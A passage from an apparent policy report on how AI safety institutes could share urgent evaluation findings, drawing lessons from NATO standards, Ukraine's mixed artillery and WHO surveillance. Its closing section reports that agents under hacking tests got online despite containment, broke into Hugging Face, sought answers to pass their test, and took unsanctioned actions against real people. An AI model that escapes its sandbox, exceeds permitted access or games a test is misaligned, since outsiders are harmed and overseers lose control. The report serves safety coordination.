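2. A may then send a named list of institutes the model's version, the test conditions, the results and its own judgement.
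3. A may not send weights, attack steps or prompts that defeat the safeguards without further consent.
4. The developer learns of the warning at the same time as B and has six hours to correct mistakes. It can't block the conclusion.
5. B may use the material only to protect the public, and deletes it after 30 days unless the developer agrees otherwise.

With this clause, B could have the main finding within an hour of A's decision. A developer might refuse to sign, but Anthropic has already accepted evaluators whose reports it can't veto, so the idea is plausible. If a developer refuses, A at least finds out before the emergency and can arrange something else. The trigger has to be narrow, or A could face political pressure to use the clause out of ordinary curiosity.

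A consent clause can't declassify a document or replace an export licence. During the June restrictions, the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown. Institutes could ask for a similar authorisation in advance, naming the counterparts that may receive test results or watch a rerun.

Sanitised summaries are useful when permission to share the full material is slow. Intelligence agencies sometimes put a "tear line" in a report, below which the text is safe to pass on. A could write its unclassified page first, with enough information for a precautionary warning to hospitals, and put the attack details in a separate annex. UK AISI discovered an incident in its own testing on 28 July 2026 and published an account in its *Incident Report* on 4 August. Seven days was fast for a public report but would be far too slow for B. Writing the page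 faster takes practice, and A should have a template ready.

A liaison officer could give B more than a summary without A having to send the full logs. B would post a specialist with a security clearance to A's office, where the specialist could read the logs on the first evening and report to B. Nothing hazardous would need to leave the building. The two institutes would have to agree in advance on what the liaison may report, and clearances take months. In the US, the liaison would still count as a foreign person under export rules.

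Britain and Canada are exploring staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office. If every member of the Network posted someone to each of the others, that would take 90 people. Posting people only to the British and American institutes, which have the most access to new models, would take 18.

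## How NATO makes forces interoperable, and where it fails

Armies have long posted liaison officers to each other because a unit may have to use what another country sends it at very short notice. AI institutes have a similar reason to do so. NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European countries, recognised the need for common standards in 1950, a year after its creation. It has since adopted hundreds of standardisation agreements, known as STANAGs, covering matters such as ammunition sizes and formats for sharing intelligence, according to NATO's *Standardization* (2022).

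A NATO (2020) database extract lists 1,149 items current on 4 November 2020, including 1,054 covering documents. Some of those are non-binding recommendations. The extract omits anything too secret for the website.

### From proposal to standard

A STANAG is usually a short document in which allies agree to implement a standard set out separately. The procedure is in a directive called AAP-03, from NATO (2022), which was still in the August 2026 catalogue of current standards published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. It has seven phases:

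1. Someone proposes a standard and explains the need, the effect on interoperability, a possible solution and the urgency. NATO's leaders can also order one from above.
2. Allies say whether they share the need and can spare people for the work. If they do, a senior committee sets a deadline and decides how much support the standard must have before it takes effect.
3. A working group looks for a suitable civilian standard, then for a NATO standard it could modify, then for an outside body to write one with. It drafts a new standard only if all of that fails.
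4. Each ally works out what the standard would cost and change at home, and sends a formal response.
5. If enough allies ratify and none objects, NATO's standardisation office allows ten working days for a last objection. Its director then promulgates the standard, which means issuing it officially.
6. Allies put the standard into their own manuals, training and purchasing rules, and report that they have done so.
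7. The working group reviews the standard at least every five years.

"Ratify" sounds like treaty law, but here it means little more than declaring an intention. An ally can choose from six responses:

| Response | What the ally declares | Does it count towards promulgation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | It agrees and gives a date | Yes |
| The same, with reservations | It agrees and gives a date, but lists parts it won't fully implement | Yes |
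| Ratifying, future implementation | It agrees but can't give a date | Yes |
| The same, with reservations | It agrees with exceptions and can't give a date | Yes |
| Not ratifying | It disagrees or can't implement the standard | No, and it stops the process only if the ally also objects |
| Not participating | It has no involvement, no staff to study the standard, or no wish to take part | No |

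Suppose the committee asks for 16 ratifications (an invented figure). If 16 allies answer "ratifying, future implementation" and nobody objects, the standard takes effect even though no country has said when it will use it.

NATO has a fast track for urgent standards, but it has the same phases with shorter deadlines, and a single objection can still stop a standard. In the normal procedure, the period for last objections alone is ten working days, seven times as long as Institute B has. NATO could therefore use these procedures to prepare for an emergency but not to respond to one.

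NATO's rule for revising standards is worth borrowing. A minor correction produces a new "version", which the committee can approve alone, while a change that affects users produces a new "edition", which the allies must ratify again. The Network could treat a clearer label in a log file as a new version and a new definition of "success" as a new edition. Institute A could then cite the exact edition it had followed.

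### Ratified but not reported

Slides from the Defense Standardization Program (2020), which runs standardisation for the US military, show a gap between agreeing on standards and implementing them. They list eleven NATO publications on joint doctrine, issued between 2008 and 2018, and the number of allies that had reported implementing each. On average, 9.5 of NATO's 29 members at the time had done so. The figures ranged from 5 to 14, with the highest for a publication on deploying forces.

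A country that hasn't reported implementing a standard may still follow it, or may have little use for it, as a landlocked ally would for the publication on oceanography, which had the fewest reports. But a commander planning an operation can't tell from a missing report whether the country follows the standard, so an unreported implementation is of limited use to anyone else. The slides also show that, for each of six standardisation boards, between 4 and 11 allies missed more than half of the 2018 meetings.

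*Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025) concludes that after decades of work the allies still can't measure their interoperability fully and accurately. Exercises produce plenty of data, but in no standard format, so it's hard to compare years or countries. NATO's database of lessons learned has several hundred entries tagged "interoperability" but no structured way to extract what they have in common. People mostly file an entry when something goes wrong, so the database is also a poor guide to what works.

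The US Army has built a better tool. Trained observers answer fixed questions about an exercise, and a spreadsheet turns their answers into a score for each area, such as intelligence. A British tool for armies to assess themselves and their partners stalled for lack of resources. Deni and colleagues suspect that NATO may have to build its own from scratch.

NATO also has no authority to enforce its standards, according to analysts cited by Finabel (2026), a research centre for European armies.

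### Compatible, interchangeable, common

NATO standardises only as far as it needs to, and defines three grades of standardisation. The last column gives a rough equivalent of each grade for AI institutes.

| Grade | Meaning | Military example | For A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Things work together without unacceptable interference | One ally's fuel hose connects to another's aircraft | A's log opens in B's software |
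| Interchangeable | One thing can replace another and meet the same need | A rifle fires another ally's approved 7.62 mm rounds | B can use A's result in place of a test of its own |
| Common | Both sides use the same thing | Two armies calculate artillery fire with the same NATO software | Both run the test in Inspect |

For evaluators, meeting a higher grade doesn't always mean meeting the lower ones. Two institutes may have Inspect in common and still be unable to substitute one's results for the other's, because their prompts or laws differ.

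NATO also uses "compatible" on a second scale, which describes forces rather than standards. According to Deni and colleagues, this scale runs from level 0 (not interoperable) through "deconflicted" and "compatible" to "integrated" at level 3. Deconflicted forces pursue a common goal in the same area with limited interaction, while integrated forces work together without technical, procedural or human barriers. NATO has given one word two meanings even though it keeps a terminology database with more than 10,000 definitions, which is a reason for caution about assuming that AI institutes share a vocabulary.

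More integration isn't always better. For disaster relief in a safe area, forces may only need to stay out of each other's way. Deni and colleagues add that NATO may want radios compatible with an adversary's, if only to communicate during a search and rescue. Similarly, few of the Network's members would send China a log containing attack steps, but they could still agree with China on a format for model names, times and telephone numbers.

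Human barriers to interoperability are easy to overlook in a field run by engineers. NATO counts mutual trust and understanding as a separate dimension of interoperability, and relies on liaison officers and shared training to make up for equipment and procedures that don't quite match.

### The Afghan network and what followed

In the early years of the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan, contributing countries brought their own classified networks. Officers from different allied armies sometimes could not send each other files even within the same headquarters, so staff kept several computers on one desk and copied information across by hand. This was slow, and most dangerous when a patrol needed another country's helicopters or guns. Finabel counts Afghanistan among the operations that exposed NATO's shortcomings in intelligence and surveillance.

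From 2010 the coalition connected these systems through the Afghan Mission Network. Countries kept their own networks but joined them to a shared core under agreed rules. For this to work, the United States also had to move information about the war onto a network its allies were allowed to access.

Engineers tested the result by "mission thread", the full chain of messages that one task requires. In a medical evacuation, the chain begins when a patrol reports a casualty and ends when a helicopter crew, perhaps from another country, has the right location and knows what injuries to expect. A test that only checked whether the two networks were connected would miss a location that arrived in the wrong format.

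The coalition had built all this during a war. Under the programme that followed, Federated Mission Networking, NATO members and partners prepare their networks beforehand. NATO issues the specifications in numbered "spirals", so that a country can state which set its equipment meets. A participant can bring its own network, extend another participant's, or have its staff work on another participant's system. The last option would suit an institute with no test range. B's specialists could hold accounts on A's evaluation platform and read the logs there, as a liaison officer would, without having to travel.

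Countries test their systems together at the yearly Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX). Deni and colleagues describe it as a place to test the interoperability specifications built into experimental and nearly ready equipment, with an emphasis on command and control. In a typical trial, one country's system sends a unit's position and engineers check that another country's system displays it correctly. If it doesn't, they can look for the fault while both teams are in the same place and no lives are at risk.

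CWIX gives much better evidence than a signature, but only about particular systems on a particular day. A country may later deploy an older version of a system, or send soldiers who have never used it. According to Deni and colleagues, secure voice and data links remain a long-standing weakness, so CWIX hasn't solved the problem.

### Ukraine's mixed artillery

NATO's best record is in small-arms ammunition. A country sends a new design of rifle round to one of two NATO test centres, in Britain and the United States, or to an approved national centre. If the design passes every test in the common manual, NATO gives it a design number and declares it interchangeable, and the crates carry a symbol to show this. The maker must then submit a production sample every year, or whenever production resumes, because later rounds can differ from the design that passed.

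This arrangement does not extend to large guns, according to *The NATO ammunition interchangeability challenge in the land domain* (European Security & Defence, 2026), by a former NATO adviser on land armaments. Testing artillery is expensive, results from open-air ranges are hard to repeat, and it is hard to choose one gun as the reference.

A 155 mm round consists of a shell, a fuze that sets it off, a propelling charge and a primer that lights the charge. A complete ammunition standard would cover whether a round fits the weapon, is safe to fire, lands where the crew aims, and can be stored and transported safely. NATO's standards cover all of this for the 7.62 mm round. For some other types they cover only the dimensions, and some types have no dedicated standard.

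For 155 mm artillery, each country tests the combinations it has bought and reports which ones worked. NATO compiles the reports in a document called AOP-29, but doesn't certify them. Countries often repeat tests that an ally has already passed, because their own rules require it and they have no agreement to recognize each other's results. The version of AOP-29 in use when the war in Ukraine began covered nothing fielded since the mid-1990s. NATO's experts expected to replace it with a continuously updated digital edition by the end of 2025.

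Ukraine received guns and ammunition from many of these countries. Modern War Institute's *Guns and Ammo*, by an American artillery officer who advised on support for Ukraine, counts 17 types of 155 mm howitzer and nearly 50 models of high-explosive shell. That makes about 850 pairings of gun and shell, and the choice of charge and fuze multiplies the number further. A NATO staff study of just five producing countries found more than 60,000 combinations, far too many to test.

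Ukrainian gunners began sending photographs of components to allied headquarters to ask whether they could fire a particular shell with a particular charge. European Security & Defence reports that the answer depended on whether some country had tested the combination and told NATO. If not, experts made an approximate judgement or could not answer.

Some equipment failed to work together even though each part met the standard. A NATO standard covers how fuzes are set electronically, including message formats and power levels. Ukrainian crews had American fuze setters and another ally's fuzes. Both complied with the standard, but the setters couldn't set the fuzes because the setters' software didn't list that fuze type. The manufacturer would have had to update the software.

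Modern War Institute reports that other mismatches, between shells and propellant charges, have damaged equipment in many recorded cases and killed some crew members. The American M107 shell, approved in 1958, is the staple of Ukraine's 155 mm supply, and it can't withstand the strongest modern charges. One American charge comes in packs of five units, but a crew can safely use no more than four with an M107, even though both the shell and the charge are compliant. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint in October 2024 says that all howitzers can still use the different rounds if operators enter the shell's specifications. That is true of the calibre, but relying on it to choose a charge would be dangerous.

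To hit a target with a safe combination of gun, shell and charge, crews also need a firing table for that combination, which relates the angle of the gun to the range. Fiorenza (2024), in *Future Artillery 2024*, reports a view from a closed conference that Ukraine was the most interoperable country in Europe, because the United States sent firing tables along with its shells, while European allies had the same shells without the tables.

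The Ukrainians also worked around the gaps. They drew up a chart of safe combinations, and their Kropyva software can build a rough firing table from two or three test shots at maximum range. The table is much better than guessing, but it is reliable only in the conditions of those shots, because wind, temperature and barrel wear all change the result.

Commercial interest helps explain why the gaps lasted. In a 2023 Reuters interview reported by Siebold, Admiral Rob Bauer, then head of NATO's military committee, compared shell makers to printer companies that make their money on ink. Warranty and maintenance contracts can also limit an army to certain brands of ammunition. According to ThePrint, 14 NATO countries had reserved the right to deviate from the artillery standard.

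The remedies came after the war had exposed the problem, even though five of the largest allies had signed an agreement on interchangeable 155 mm weapons and ammunition in 2009. NATO allies announced in July 2026 that they would develop a generic 155 mm munition, according to Janes (2026). Chomsky reports in *European Defence Agency to coordinate €50 million programme to harmonise 155mm ammunition* that the European Commission is paying €50 million for a programme to harmonise national ammunition tests. NATO is also working on a scheme for countries to recognise each other's test certificates.

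### What institutes could copy

The fuze setter is probably the most useful warning for the Network. Two institutes could both follow the Network's July 2026 guidance, and one institute's software could still reject the other's log because it doesn't recognise a new type of tool call. Checking each institute against the guidance won't catch that, so somebody has to send a real file and see whether the recipient can read it. If ten institutes each sent a file to every other, there would be 90 exchanges, which technical staff could complete in a week using harmless logs.

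The exchange should follow a whole mission thread. A sends a finding, B's duty officer receives it, a specialist opens the log, and B writes a paragraph for its minister. A then checks that the paragraph matches what A meant. The Network has practised the technical part of this chain in its joint tests, and proposed crisis exercises would go further.

NATO's system of reservations would also work well for AI safety institutes. A country that can't follow part of a standard says so in writing, and NATO stores the response in a database. Suppose B's secrecy law prevents it from keeping transcripts for more than 30 days. If B records that as a reservation, A knows before an emergency that it won't be able to get older transcripts from B. Otherwise, A would find out only when it asked for one. Fourteen reservations on one artillery standard are a bad sign, but a planner can prepare for them much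 more easily than for exceptions that countries never disclosed.

The Network could publish a table showing whether each member has agreed to the guidance, which parts it doesn't follow, when it began using the rest, and when another institute last successfully used one of its results. Only the last entry is evidence that other institutes can use the member's results. NATO's experience suggests that members will neglect the reporting unless it takes only a few minutes, so the test software could fill in some of the table automatically.

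AOP-29 is a good idea, but NATO let it become outdated. Institutes can't test every combination of model, safeguards, tools and token budget any more than armies can fire every combination of shell and charge. They could keep a shared list of tested configurations, with the date of each test and a contact, without implying that anyone else endorses the result. If a configuration isn't on the list, B could follow Kropyva's example and run two or three quick tasks with known results before relying on its own setup.

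Buyers have some leverage to get a standard adopted even when nobody can enforce it. When NATO's procurement agency buys standard small-arms ammunition through a partnership of allies, it buys only NATO-qualified designs. Governments that hire outside evaluators could likewise require the agreed log format in their contracts.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A treaty commits NATO's members to defend each other, and a NATO command evaluates their units. Units must meet NATO standards to qualify for some of the alliance's forces. The Network has no treaty, no commander and no comparable benefit to withhold from institutes that don't meet its standards. If NATO struggles to collect implementation reports even with these advantages, ten AI institutes shouldn't expect goodwill to be enough. Their task is easier in one respect, because changing a log format may take an engineer a few weeks,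 while an army may keep the same howitzer for decades.

A more serious difference is that AI changes much faster than artillery. Ukraine's gunners depend on a shell that dates from 1958, and even a fast-track NATO standard can go two years before its first review. In April 2026 a model beat UK AISI's small test network for the first time, and by December two others had beaten its hardest network in every completed run. A standard that named a particular test or token budget would be obsolete before ten governments had ratified it. Institutes should therefore standardise what changes slowly, such as the entries in a log and the meaning of "without human help", and leave the choice of test to the people running it.

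Defence firms have some of the same power as AI developers. They often own the technical data for a munition and may not want competitors to see it. But an army that has a gun and shells can fire them without asking the manufacturer, as Ukraine's did while it worked out its own firing tables. B can't do the same with a model on a company's servers. It needs the company's permission to remove the safeguards, and the company can change the model between A's test and B's. An institute has roughly the same freedom as the army only with open-weight models.

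Artillery crews also find out quickly when a shell and gun are mismatched, because the shell falls short or the barrel is damaged. If B misreads A's finding and advises its government to wait, nothing visible happens until an attacker uses the model. If no attack comes, B may never learn that it misunderstood.

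## How disease surveillance makes national results comparable

Public health laboratories can catch misunderstandings like B's early, because organisers regularly send them samples with known contents and compare their answers. Governments must also by law report dangerous outbreaks within 24 hours. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, coordinates both arrangements, and has had more success with the sample testing than with getting governments to report on time.

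### The influenza network

WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS) began in 1952 and now links about 150 institutions. Doctors send swabs from patients to a national influenza centre, which identifies the virus. The centre forwards a selection of viruses, and anything it can't identify, to a WHO collaborating centre for detailed study. Twice a year, experts use the findings to recommend which viruses the next vaccine should protect against.

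In return, according to WHO, the network provides laboratories with reagents (the prepared ingredients of a test), reference panels, and viruses for making vaccines. Using the same reagents removes one reason for two laboratories' results to differ. Shared reagents also save time. WHO/Europe's *Laboratory preparedness and response* reports that in 2009 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent test kits to national centres worldwide within weeks of the first detection of a new pandemic virus. The centres didn't have to design their own tests while the virus was spreading.

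### Samples with known contents

WHO started its influenza proficiency tests in 2007, and 194 laboratories took part in the 2024 round, according to WHO (2026). Only about 51 of them (26.3%) did the optional part on resistance to the main class of influenza drugs. WHO's experts use the results to decide which centres need training.

*External quality assessment for molecular detection, subtyping and characterisation* (Meijer, 2025) describes a European test, run in the same year, of how well laboratories detect, subtype and characterise influenza viruses. The organisers prepared 14 samples of heat-inactivated influenza viruses from birds, pigs and people, plus one sample with no virus. They included one H5N1 bird flu virus at several concentrations to find the smallest amount each laboratory could detect. Two French laboratories tried out the panel first, with the samples in random order.

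All 30 participating laboratories, from 27 countries, detected every influenza A subtype in the panel. The EU's disease agency, ECDC, told its national contacts that all 30 also identified H5, the group that includes H5N1, but only 20 detected H5N1 at a very low concentration. The other ten, and anyone who relies on their results, now know that their tests can miss a small amount of virus. Results were worse in 2006, when 87 laboratories in 34 countries tested a panel and the share that correctly identified a positive sample ranged from 35% to 98%, depending on the sample.

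A laboratory can earn recognition through a good record. PoultryMed's *WHO amends criteria used to confirm H5 infection* (2007) reports that in August 2007 WHO decided to accept positive H5 results from national laboratories that had passed its proficiency test and had correctly identified H5 viruses in at least three earlier cases. This was a narrow form of mutual recognition, covering only positive results from one kind of test for one group of viruses. The three earlier cases are weak evidence by themselves, since a laboratory that is wrong 10% of the time would still get three in a row right 73% of the time (0.9³).

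AI institutes could copy this arrangement with evaluation logs. An organiser could send each institute twenty logs of simulated break-ins and ask which runs succeeded without help. Some would be real successes, and others would depend on a shortcut such as a misplaced password. The organiser would know the right answers because it had set up the runs. An institute that misreads one log in ten would have only about a 12% chance of getting all twenty right. Institutes that passed could agree to accept each other's reading of that type of log, which would save B most of a day.

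### From 125 methods to one unit

Tests that detect a virus give a yes or a no, but many other laboratory results are quantities, which laboratories may measure on different scales. This became a problem in 2020, when researchers wanted to compare the antibodies that coronavirus vaccines produced. They could use a binding test, which measures how many antibodies in a blood sample attach to part of the virus, or a neutralisation test, which measures how well the sample stops the virus from infecting cells. In both tests, laboratories dilute the sample until the effect disappears, so the result depends on how each laboratory sets up the test.

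Knezevic, Mattiuzzo and colleagues (2022), in *WHO International Standard for evaluation of the antibody response to COVID-19 vaccines*, compare three early trials:

| Vaccine | Binding test | Neutralisation test |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford–AstraZeneca, 28 days after the first dose | 157 | 218 or 51, depending on the method |
| CanSino, high dose, after 28 days | 656.5 | 19.5 |
| Gamaleya, two doses, after 42 days | 14,703 | 49.25 |

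The Gamaleya vaccine looks about 94 times as strong as the Oxford one in the binding test, but about equal or much weaker in the neutralisation test. Knezevic and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from these figures whether the vaccines produce similar responses.

The solution was a reference material, a sample that every laboratory can test alongside its own. WHO mixed plasma from 11 recovered patients, divided it into small glass containers and assigned each one 250 international units (IU) of neutralising strength. Dissolved in a quarter of a millilitre, that is 1,000 IU per millilitre. Laboratories can then convert their results:

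strength of sample = (reading for sample ÷ reading for standard) × 1,000 IU/mL

If one laboratory reads 2,000 for the standard and 400 for a patient, while another reads 500 and 100, both would report 200 IU/mL. The unit is arbitrary because plasma contains a mixture of antibodies, so their weight wouldn't show how well they work.

To check that this worked, 44 laboratories in 15 countries tested the candidate standard and other samples by 125 methods, including 78 binding tests and 27 neutralisation tests. (WHO (2020) counts 51 laboratories.) The laboratories' results for live virus agreed much more closely when expressed relative to the standard. Agreement also depended on what they measured. For one plasma sample, the estimated neutralising strength was 1,300 IU/mL, with a 95% range of 981 to 1,719. For antibodies to the nucleoprotein, a different part of the virus, the top of the range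 was about 12 times the bottom. WHO's expert committee gave the standard an official value only for neutralisation and asked for more data on binding tests.

The standard reached laboratories on 18 December 2020, almost eleven months after WHO had declared an emergency. But since May, researchers had been using a temporary substitute made from one recovered patient's plasma. Later tests calibrated the substitute against the standard, so its more than 250 users could convert their old results. In an emergency, AI institutes could likewise start with an imperfect common reference and keep their raw results to convert later.

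### Where a common unit fails

Laboratories can report very different numbers for the same sample even when there is an official reference. For *Three rounds of a national external quality assessment* (2023), Buchta, Springer and colleagues sent blood samples, including an undisclosed duplicate, to 61 Austrian laboratories in 2021 and 2022 and asked them to treat the samples like any patient's. Laboratories using the same commercial test agreed closely and gave nearly identical results for the duplicates. But for one recovered patient, the median result was 964.3 units with Roche's test and 120.0 with Abbott's, although both companies used WHO's common unit for binding tests.

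A fixed conversion factor wouldn't solve this, because the ratio between the tests varied from patient to patient. Roche's test gave the lowest readings for recently infected people but the highest for vaccinated people. The tests also gave different results for change over time. Between two samples from one vaccinated person, antibodies fell by 76% on Abbott's test and 39% on Roche's.

References can also run out or become outdated. WHO (2022) reports that laboratories had used up the first antibody standard by August 2021, eight months after its release. The British laboratory that supplied it made a second from the plasma of seven recovered people, which it chose to resemble the first, according to NIBSC's *2nd International Standard for anti-SARS-CoV-2 immunoglobulin* (2022). By then the virus had changed, and *Assessment of the Biological Impact of SARS-CoV-2 Genetic Variation* found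 that a related reference plasma neutralised two Omicron variants 420 and 450 times less well than the original virus. WHO therefore added references for the newer variants, and *A Global Collaborative Comparison of SARS-CoV-2 Antigenicity Across 15 Laboratories* (2024) reports close agreement between laboratories that used common reagents.

### A reference model for AI

A frozen model could serve as a reference material for AI evaluation. Institutes would choose an open-weight model, publish a digital fingerprint of its files, fix the software and settings, and agree on its score on a particular test. Suppose they agree that it solves 40% of 100 hacking puzzles. Before testing a new model, B runs the frozen one and gets 28%. Chance would rarely cause a gap that large, so B would look for a fault in its setup. This check would probably have caught the parsing error that lowered Singapore's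 score by six points in the Network's pilot. The agreed score should be a range, because the same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware.

Using the frozen model to convert scores would be less reliable because, as with the antibody tests, conversion works only if a fault lowers both models' scores by the same proportion. Suppose B's scorer misses one in ten correct answers from any model. The frozen model scores 36% instead of 40%, and a new model scores 72% instead of 80%. Multiplying B's result by 40/36 gives the correct 80%. Now suppose B instead sets the token limit too low. The frozen model still scores 40% because it stops early on hard puzzles even without the limit, but the new model uses more tokens, gets cut off and falls to 60%. B's check doesn't detect the fault because the frozen model's score hasn't changed.

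The reference should therefore be about as capable as the models institutes want to test. WHO similarly preferred patients' plasma as a standard because it closely resembles the samples laboratories analyse. An AI reference would need replacing often. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded in UK AISI's Zero Energy test, and a reference model that always scores zero can't reveal a fault that lowers scores.

A model on a company's servers would be a poor reference because institutes couldn't tell whether a lower score came from the company changing the model or from a fault in their own setup.

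If the test leaks, new models may learn the answers in training, but the frozen model can't, so its score stays at 40%. B's check would still pass even though the test no longer measures what new models can do. Institutes could catch this by keeping a second set of puzzles secret and checking whether new models do much worse on it.

AI institutes have two advantages over laboratories. They can copy a frozen model without using it up, and sharing an older open-weight model adds little danger because anyone can already download it. Laboratories reduce the danger of their samples by using heat-inactivated viruses. But the people who prepare a virus sample know what they put in it, whereas nobody knows a model's true ability. Even if several institutes measure the same score, they could all have made the same mistake.

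### The four questions

Governments report outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. The current version dates from 2005. When officials learn of a worrying event, they answer four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

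If any two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. For smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype, governments skip the questions and must report even a single case. Each country has a contact point that WHO can reach at any hour. WHO can also ask a government whether unofficial reports, such as news articles, are true, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

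If "public safety" replaced "public health" in the four questions, the answers for A's finding would probably all be yes. A model that can break into well-defended networks is a serious and fairly unexpected danger, it is on sale in several countries, and other governments might block it. Unlike most of the AI reporting laws, the questions don't require that someone has already been harmed. Officials can also report a danger before they know its cause, which is usually when other countries most need to hear about it.

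Governments have up to 48 hours to complete the assessment, and the 24-hour deadline starts only after that. A warning can therefore be on time and still take three days, which would be too late for B.

The amended regulations, in force since 19 September 2025, keep the four questions and add a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. Italy, Israel and others also rejected them, and the older text still applies to all of these countries. A government that rejects the new alert level must still report a new influenza virus. The Network could likewise keep the duty to warn separate from changes that some members may refuse.

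### How quickly governments report

Many governments still report outbreaks late. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target* (Bochner et al., 2023) examined 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Only 54% were detected within a week of starting, and 71% were reported to the responsible health authority within a day of detection. The 71% covers only reports within a country, which are easier to make than reports abroad. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma et al., 2020) found that countries detected outbreaks faster between 2017 and 2019 but took longer to notify WHO.

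The start of the coronavirus pandemic is the best-known case. WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan from public reports on 31 December 2019 and asked China about it the next day. China replied on 3 January, about a day late. By then Chinese government laboratories had sequenced the virus, but nobody published a sequence until a team in Shanghai did on 11 January. Scientists elsewhere needed a sequence to design tests.

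Governments hesitate to report partly because the fourth question covers events for which other countries may punish them. South Africa reported the Omicron variant promptly in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from the region. The regulations allow no fines for late reporting and offer little protection to countries that report on time. Similarly, if an AI institute warned others about a model made in its own country, they could respond by blocking that country's products. Institutes could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on moderate first responses, such as a private warning to hospitals.

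### Indonesia and the price of samples

Governments may also withhold the samples themselves. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, stopped sending samples of the virus to WHO's network. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Indonesia had provided the virus for free but would have had to buy the vaccine, and there might not have been any available. Health officials abroad warned that without new samples they might miss a change that let the virus spread between people.

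According to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework*, governments took four years to agree on this remedy and adopted it unanimously in May 2011. Countries send influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic to GISRS, WHO's influenza surveillance network. In return, manufacturers that use the network pay an annual contribution and sign contracts with WHO, in which a vaccine maker can promise, for example, to donate at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*, WHO's Huvos describes the sharing of viruses and of benefits as "on an equal footing". The contributions have supported laboratories and other preparations in 86 countries.

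The framework hasn't faced a severe influenza pandemic, so nobody knows whether governments will let manufacturers export the promised vaccines. But in ordinary years a laboratory that sends viruses gets training and equipment in return.

Some of the Network's members could end up in Indonesia's position. If someone used an American model to attack Kenya's hospitals, the logs would help the developer fix its safeguards and help other institutes write better tests, but Kenya's institute might still be unable to test the next model. It would have more reason to send logs promptly if the Network guaranteed it the resulting warnings and test results, and some access to models.

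### Negotiations over an annex

Governments are now trying to extend this exchange to other dangerous pathogens. WHO says its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. They left its most disputed part, on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, for an annex. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year.

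*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two main proposals, one from the Africa Group and one from the EU. Both include a laboratory network, recognised databases of genetic sequences, and binding contracts with companies. They differ over who should hold the samples and data, on what terms others may use them, and when a company should start to owe something in return. Governments also disagree about whether to write full contracts into the annex or only minimum terms.

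Governments haven't agreed on the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" either. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that talks in September ended without consensus on this or on which laboratories and databases should take part, though delegates thought they were getting closer. After another round in November, governments repeated their aim of finishing in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

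Governments still have to notify WHO of outbreaks while they argue about the annex, because the International Health Regulations require it. AI institutes should likewise negotiate urgent warnings separately from access to models. If they combine the two in one deal, they may wait years for either.

### A faulty test with no approved substitute

The CDC, which had supplied test kits to the world in 2009, also designed the first American coronavirus test in 2020. In early February it sent kits to state and local laboratories. Before testing patients, staff there tried the kits on samples that contained no virus, and many got positive results. A later investigation found that one part of the test had been contaminated and another could react without any virus present.

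Laboratories in many countries were already using a working alternative, a protocol from the Charité hospital in Berlin that WHO had published on 13 January. But once the US government had declared an emergency, American laboratories needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their own tests, including any based on the German protocol. The CDC acknowledged the fault in its test on 12 February. About two weeks later, officials let laboratories drop one of the faulty parts, and on 29 February the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start using their own tests while their applications were pending. The virus had spread largely undetected in the meantime.

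Checking the kits on samples without virus worked well and took only a few days. The rules caused a longer delay because they left most laboratories with no legal substitute. An AI institute could have the same problem if its government accepted evidence from only one test or one piece of software. B's government could avoid this by approving a second test in advance and deciding beforehand who may switch to it outside working hours.

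### Where a virus differs from a model

No company owns a natural virus or can claim it as a trade secret. Governments can withhold samples, but usually only until the virus reaches other countries, whose laboratories can collect their own. Thailand confirmed its first coronavirus case on 13 January 2020, two days after the Shanghai team published the virus's sequence. People in a hundred countries may use an AI model on a company's servers without any institute getting a copy, so evaluating the model depends more on the developer's consent than disease surveillance depends on any government's.

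The Network also lacks a body like WHO. When the first reports came from Wuhan, WHO could ask China about them, and China had a legal duty to answer. If B hears a rumour about a dangerous model, it can ring A, the developer or the Network's British coordinator, but none of them has to reply. A rule that institutes must give each other a first answer within a day would be easier to negotiate than access to models. That answer could be only that the rumour was true and more information would follow.

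## The incidents of July 2026 and the agreements that followed

No such rule existed in July 2026, when AI agents under test attacked outsiders twice within three weeks. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. From 25 to 28 July, agents that UK AISI was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them against real people. Both times, people urgently needed to know what another organisation had seen, so the incidents partly show how Institute B would fare.

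### Nine days to connect two investigations

OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable internal model. It had switched off some safeguards and was trying to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got online anyway and looked for material that would help them pass the test.

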